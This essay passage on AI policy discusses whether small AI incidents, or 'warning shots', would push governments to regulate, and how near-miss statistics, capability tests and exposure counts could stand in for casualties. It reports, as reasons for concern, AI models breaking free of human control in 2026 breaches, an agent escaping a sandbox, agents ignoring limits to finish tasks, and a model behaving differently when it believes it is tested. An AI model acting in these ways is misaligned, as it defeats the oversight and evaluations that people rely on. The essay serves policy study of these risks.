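People who worry about catastrophic AI call a smaller event that might alert governments a "warning shot", and the breach revived the term. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the breach as a warning not to make the models any smarter.

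The most hopeful writers think small incidents may be enough to bring rules. *Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that most people don't yet understand the danger, and that smaller incidents and public statements can correct this without mass deaths. Politicians' own lives are also at stake, as they would be in a war. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before the first test. But governments first responded by building the bomb, and they agreed to limits much later.

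Another essay titled *Warning shots*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, as an example of a shock that changed institutions. The satellite hurt nobody, but the United States quickly increased its spending on rockets and science, the kind of reaction that opponents of rapid AI development fear.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, on the forum LessWrong, lists the conditions an event would have to meet to make governments restrain AI development. It would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a strong impression. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy would have to be available. A pandemic started with AI's help might not lead to restraint because nobody could trace it, just as the origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. It would also give companies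 a reason to build more AI for medicine.

Cyberattacks do better on that list, but people get used to them, and the impression they make depends on who notices. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut it down, and drivers in the American south-east queued for petrol, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 made little impression outside the security field.

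*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the companion website to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that AI developers would find it harder to learn from an accident than NASA did. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes and rebuild the spacecraft. AI developers cannot take a model apart in the same way, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The page adds that any disaster people survive would probably come from a fairly weak system, and that companies could blame the criminal who used it or propose a smarter model as the remedy.

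Governments may also respond to a shock with the wrong law. According to the same website, the United States reacted to the 11 September 2001 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sees a similar danger in the Hugging Face breach and argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments hire experts and secure access to information now, since an unprepared government may regulate too harshly or incompetently. They oppose strict rules made far in advance, citing a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

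Much of this disagreement is about which rules people want. The sceptics are thinking of a halt to the most advanced AI development, which would cost companies and governments a great deal, and small incidents probably won't bring that about. Reporting duties and outside audits cost far less, and officials demanded both within months of the 2026 breaches. Both sides agree that somebody has to draft the rules before the event. One open research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is which past warnings led to effective change.

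### When small accidents mislead

Technical arguments for studying near misses often rely on a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published in 1931. He wrote that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would prevent the large ones at the top.

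The evidence for the ratio is poor. The safety consultant Fred Manuele could not find Heinrich's records and showed that Heinrich's description of the data changed between editions of his book. Heinrich had also limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind involving the same person, so it might describe a worker who keeps slipping on one wet floor, but it cannot link slips to explosions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. That figure is best read as "much more often" and not as a constant.

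An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. The panel that investigated BP's American refineries found that the company had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But that rate counted injuries such as sprained ankles and did not measure dangers such as overfilled equipment. The near miss at Dulles was valuable because the two crews made the same mistake, not because of any ratio of small accidents to large ones. In AI, an agent's escape from a sandbox probably shares a cause with a more dangerous escape, while a chatbot's invention of a court case probably does not.

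Near misses can also make people less careful. Engineers found damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights that ended safely. Managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and the *Challenger* broke up, killing seven people. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot does not make the next one safe.

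Arithmetic explains why a clean record proves so little. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for the calculation that showed how many bomblets a tester must fire. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at the same 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure:

3 / 10,000 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

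If people then use it 10 million times, that rate would produce:

0.0003 × 10,000,000 = 3,000 failures

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the 10,000 tasks are too few to establish that. Testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a rate of more than one failure in 10 million uses. As with the bomblets, the result holds only if the test resembles real use. An agent may behave differently when it believes it is in a simulation, and in 2026 an Anthropic model mistook a real network for one.

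### Measures that could stand in for casualties

To act before a disaster, governments need to measure something other than victims. The ozone case suggests checking, for each measure, whether its pathway to harm is known, whether it has a baseline, and whether people outside the companies can collect it.

| Measure | Known pathway to harm | Baseline | Independent of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
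| Capability tests, such as whether a model can break into a defended network | Fairly clear, but someone or something must use the ability | Good, if testers can run the same test on older models | Yes, if outside testers get access before release |
| Behaviour tests, such as whether an agent ignores a limit when that would help it finish a task | Clear, if behaviour in the test matches behaviour in use | Good, on the same condition | Partly, since companies also use models that they never release |
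| Near misses per million uses | Clear only where the near miss and the disaster would share a cause | Poor, because definitions and search effort keep changing | No, since companies hold the logs |
| Exposure, such as the number of hospitals where an agent can change prescriptions | Uncertain, as exposure is not harm | Possible, if someone starts counting now | Yes, through surveys of the hospitals |

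Capability tests come closest to the ozone measurements. Government institutes can run them, and a result such as a successful break-in is hard to dispute. But the tests don't show how often a model will do the damage it is capable of. Governments banned blinding lasers on a similar forecast of harm, but those weapons were of little use to them, whereas a model that can break into networks can also help defend networks.

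Near-miss rates resemble casualty rates more than any other measure does, but they are the least ready to use, partly because organisations still record AI incidents in incompatible ways, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found. The counts are also small. Anthropic reported three breaches in 141,006 test runs, and even if it found every breach in those runs, the true rate could be as high as about one in 18,000. A regulator could not tell whether next year's figure was an improvement unless the company searched its logs the same way both times.

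Exposure is the cheapest to start measuring, and a delay in measuring it would do the most damage. For AI, old models and logs are the equivalent of the early baby teeth in St Louis. Companies routinely withdraw models and delete records, and without those models and records nobody will be able to run a new test on the systems of 2026 or find out how much access their agents had.
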